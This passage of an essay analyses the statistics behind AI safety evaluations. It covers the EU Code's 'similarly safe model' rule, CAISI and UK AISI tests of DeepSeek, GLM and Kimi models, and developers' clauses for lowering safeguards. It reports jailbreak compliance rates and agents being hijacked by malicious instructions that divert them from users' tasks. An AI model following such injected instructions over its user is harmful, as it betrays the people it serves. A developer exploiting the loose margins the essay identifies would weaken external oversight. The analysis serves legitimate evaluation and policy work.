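2. The new model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are all lower than or equal to the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error".
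3. The developer knows of no difference between the models, and no other reason, that would make the risk materially higher.

The second condition suits tests of dangerous capabilities, where a lower score is safer. Developers may ignore minor increases in capability that don't materially raise the risk.

A model that qualifies has lighter duties:

| Duty | Normal rule | Similarly safe or safer model |
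|---|---|---|
| Independent external evaluation | Required, unless the developer can't find qualified evaluators | Not required for that risk |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Required | Not required for that risk |
| New report every six months on the developer's most capable models | Required, with some exceptions | Not required if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
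| Public summary of the report | Required where needed to assess or reduce risk | Not required |

The developer still has to identify the risks, run its own tests and explain to the AI Office how both models meet the conditions. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to carry out the duties it skipped.

### No margin, confidence level or common test

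The Code doesn't specify how large an increase in a score can be and still count as negligible, how confident the developer must be or which benchmarks to use. Its glossary lists large enough samples, statistical significance and statistical power among the ways to show that an evaluation is sound, but sets no minimum for any of them.

Some tolerance is necessary because, if two identical models took 10 separate benchmarks, the new one would score no higher on all 10 only about once in 1,000 times, ignoring ties. A developer might therefore accept any increase that isn't statistically significant, but this would reward using small tests, which are less likely to detect a real increase.

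Suppose the reference model completes 20% of a set of hazardous tasks and the new model completes 28%:

| Tasks per model | Increase (95% interval, in points) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | +8 (−4 to +20) | No |
| 1,000 | +8 (+4 to +12) | Yes |

The smaller test doesn't show that the models are similar, since the new one could be 20 points more capable. If the true rates were 20% and 30%, a test of 100 tasks would miss the difference more than 60% of the time. A non-inferiority test, which must show that any increase is below a set margin, takes much more evidence. With a margin of 5 points and two models that both complete 20% of tasks, a developer needs about 1,000 tasks per model for an 80% chance of showing this.

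Another sentence in the Code supports the stricter approach by requiring developers to allow for measurement error and missing information with a "sufficiently wide safety margin". A noisier test should therefore make it harder to qualify. A developer that treated a non-significant increase as proof of similarity would misapply the rule, but the AI Office would have no numerical standard to enforce.

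These invented figures show only how a developer could misread the rule. Outsiders would struggle to find out whether any developer has, because a developer doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that qualifies.

### The case for the rule

Developers release many variants of their models, and fully assessing each one would take scarce experts away from studying new dangers. The Code suggests giving evaluation teams at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. It also states as a principle that developers needn't repeat assessments that are still appropriate.

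The rule relies on knowledge of both models as well as on scores. A developer that makes a smaller version of its own model knows what data, training and safeguards the two share, which can be better evidence of similarity than a few hundred test cases. Because the rule requires detailed knowledge of the reference model, developers largely can't claim similarity to a competitor's closed model. But a developer can only account for differences it knows about, and the rule lets it skip some checks that might find others, including external evaluation.

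Two features of the reference conditions weaken this defence. First, a model released before the chapter came out can serve as a reference without a full assessment under the Code. Second, the Code doesn't explicitly prevent a model that qualified as similarly safe from becoming the reference for the next one. The six-month provision suggests that this isn't allowed, because it treats the skipped checks as unfinished parts of the full assessment. If it were allowed, small increases in risk could accumulate over several releases.

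The drafters expected the AI Office to fill gaps, and in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu they asked it to keep adding guidance on how to comply. They said they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. Meanwhile, developers are likely to write their own criteria. METR (2025) published a template for safety frameworks that includes a section on similarly safe models. The AI Office could close the main gap by setting a margin for each risk and requiring the upper end of the interval for the increase in risk to be below that margin. For the most severe risks, the margin would have to be very small, and many developers would find a full assessment cheaper than the extra testing.

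### American tests of Chinese models

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, compares Chinese models with American ones. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, compares three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. When evaluators used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents based on that DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those based on the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task.

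The announcement gives no sample sizes or intervals, but the jailbreak gap is too large to be due to chance. If 94% is a simple share of requests, there were at least 16 requests, and even for 15 out of 16 the exact 95% interval starts at about 70%. The 12-fold figure is harder to judge because it depends on how rarely the American models failed. If the rates had been 36 in 100 and 3 in 100, the 95% interval for the ratio would run from about 4 to 38.

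In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on benchmarks it had fixed in advance, which answers the suspicion that it picks tests American models win. It used an item response model to combine the results into a capability score, on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 (± 28) and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini scored 749 (± 46), which CAISI calls similar. If the errors are independent, the difference is 51 points with a margin of 54, so the two could be level or DeepSeek V4 could have almost 1.8 times GPT-5.4 mini's odds of solving a task. CAISI gave no interval for its main finding, that DeepSeek V4 is about eight months behind the American frontier.

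In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) examined safeguards as well as capabilities. Its test of malicious cyber requests had only 30 prompts, so two models with compliance rates near 50% would have to differ by about 25 points for an unpaired statistical test to distinguish them. In another test, GLM-5.2 never refused to help develop software exploits, but with only 10 tasks, its true refusal rate could be as high as 26%.

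For each model, CAISI also reported results for the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. If it chose that jailbreak using the same 30 requests it reported results on, the results are too high. A model that complied with a random 5% of requests under every jailbreak would appear to comply with about 14%. CAISI avoided this problem in its test of agent hijacking by using one set of cases to choose the most effective of 31 public attacks and a separate set to measure its success rate.

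The ± figures in CAISI's summary table are easy to misread because the caption doesn't define them. Charts of the same benchmarks label their error bars as standard errors, but other charts in the report use 95% intervals. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-5.5 scored 95.5 (± 1.5) and GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 (± 2.0). Treating the ± figures as standard errors gives a 95% margin of about 4.9 points on the difference, so the 4.1-point gap is unresolved. A reader who mistook them for 95% margins would calculate a margin of 2.5 points and conclude that the gap was real. The table also gives GPT-5.5 a score of 100.0 ± 0.0 on a set of 30 mathematics problems, which is the same false certainty that the textbook formula produces when a model never fails.

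The test conditions also differed. In the safeguard tests, the American models had their usual filters, while GLM-5.2 had none added, because companies that run it themselves may not add any. In the capability tests, CAISI had the American models' filters switched off to measure the models' full capabilities. Each setup suits what it was meant to measure, but a reader can't combine the two sets of results into one comparison of real-world danger. CAISI also warns that Z.ai's own service might give different results, and that anyone hosting an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. Its figures for how easily people can misuse GLM-5.2 are therefore lower limits.

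CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, later that month. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it "significantly below" the strongest models on hacking tasks:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest models |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits that run an attacker's code | 0 of 41 tasks | 20 of 41 on average |
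| Average progress through a simulated network attack | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 attempts | 6 and 7 of 10 attempts |

The first row is decisive because Kimi K3's one-sided upper limit is about 7%. The results for completed attacks are weaker evidence, since by Fisher's exact test 1 in 10 differs significantly from 7 in 10 (p = 0.02) but not quite from 6 in 10 (p = 0.06). The institutes called their results preliminary. They gave Kimi K3 a wider interval for overall cyber capability because its estimate came from a single benchmark.

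They also reported that Kimi K3 scored 32% on that benchmark, ExploitBench, and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Earlier in July, CAISI had given GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% (± 0.9). The later assessment doesn't explain the change, so a new model's score can't be reliably compared with one from an earlier report.

### How officials and the press summarised the results

When NIST announced the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that they showed "American AI dominates". This went beyond the evidence, because the four American models came from only two companies. Hansen (2025), writing for the news site MeriTalk, pointed out that xAI's Grok was not among them. Grok models have since done badly in independent safety tests, including FAR.AI's jailbreak searches. NIST also generalised too far in its announcement. Under a heading that DeepSeek models cost more than comparable American ones,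 it reported that one American model cost 35% less on average.

Some press accounts added errors. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reported that the study found DeepSeek slower than some American rivals, but NIST's announcement contains no results on speed. The subheading of *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026) stated that Kimi K3 has no safeguards against offensive use, but the two institutes had found only that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks in their tests. The article itself describes this finding more accurately.

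TechInformed reported two limits of the Kimi K3 comparison: the American models had their system-level safeguards disabled, and one completed attack doesn't show how reliably Kimi K3 could attack corporate networks. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026) gave the eight-month figure without an interval, as CAISI had.

A low capability score can also support opposite conclusions. Lutnick presented the Kimi K3 results as evidence of American leadership. Under the EU's rule, the same scores would count in Kimi K3's favour, because a model that can't write a working exploit is less dangerous. Officials who cite such comparisons should say whether they are discussing competitiveness or safety.

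### NIST's guidance on statistics

NIST published its main guidance on these problems in February 2026, in the study by Keller and colleagues that distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on similar questions in general. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, the guidance responds to evaluations that leave their assumptions unstated, mix up different measures of performance or fail to quantify uncertainty properly. The study analysed 22 models on three benchmarks, according to Future Ethics' *We Don't Measure AI As Well As We Think We Do*.

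Keller and colleagues recommend that evaluators specify a statistical model, and they use a generalized linear mixed model. A simple version is a Rasch model in which the questions' difficulties are a random sample from a wider population. Fitting it shows which questions are unusually hard and how much of the variation comes from differences between questions, so the evaluator can decide whether to add questions or repeat runs.

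CAISI's ExploitBench scores show how much the choice of population can change the standard error. The benchmark has 41 software vulnerabilities, each with 16 separate results to achieve, or 656 in all. CAISI's standard errors for four models are between 0.9 and 1.1 points, about what the textbook formula gives for three runs if all the results are independent. But a model that makes no progress on a vulnerability will miss many of its 16 results together. For a conclusion about vulnerabilities in general, there are only 41 independent cases, and the standard error on GLM-5.2's score of 21.4% could be as large as 6.4 points.

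NIST has also drafted voluntary practices for automated benchmarks. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton, describes the three stages of these practices: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. In November, NIST invited comments on another draft, about measuring how much AI systems add to what people can do, in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

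### When a competitor's model changes the safeguards

The EU's Code also lets another company's release reduce a developer's duties. Developers normally have to protect their models against theft, but a model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. This is probably because a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free.

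The Code doesn't explain how to decide which model is inferior when each is better at some tasks. In CAISI's GLM-5.2 report, GLM-5.2 scored higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro on six of the eight benchmarks they shared and lower on two. CAISI gives standard errors for both models on seven of the eight, and none of those seven differences exceeds its 95% margin. Both models are already public, but if DeepSeek V4 Pro were closed, these results wouldn't settle whether it was exempt. A developer could claim the exemption because its model had a lower average, even if the model was better at the one task that mattered to an attacker.

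Some developers have written similar clauses into their safety frameworks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if another company releases a highly capable model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm this rigorously and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's and share information to support that claim. A looser clause in Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy allows Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor's weaker ones already pose a serious risk to the world, on the grounds that Anthropic would add little to that risk.

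Neither clause sets a test, a margin or a confidence level. OpenAI's condition that its safeguards remain stronger may be impossible to verify. FAR.AI searched four models for jailbreaks that would unlock help with biological weapons and found none, so its results couldn't show whose safeguards were stronger. A developer also can't inspect a competitor's internal monitoring. An independent evaluator could provide better evidence by testing both companies' models under the same conditions. If it still wasn't clear whose safeguards were stronger, the developer should keep its own as they are.
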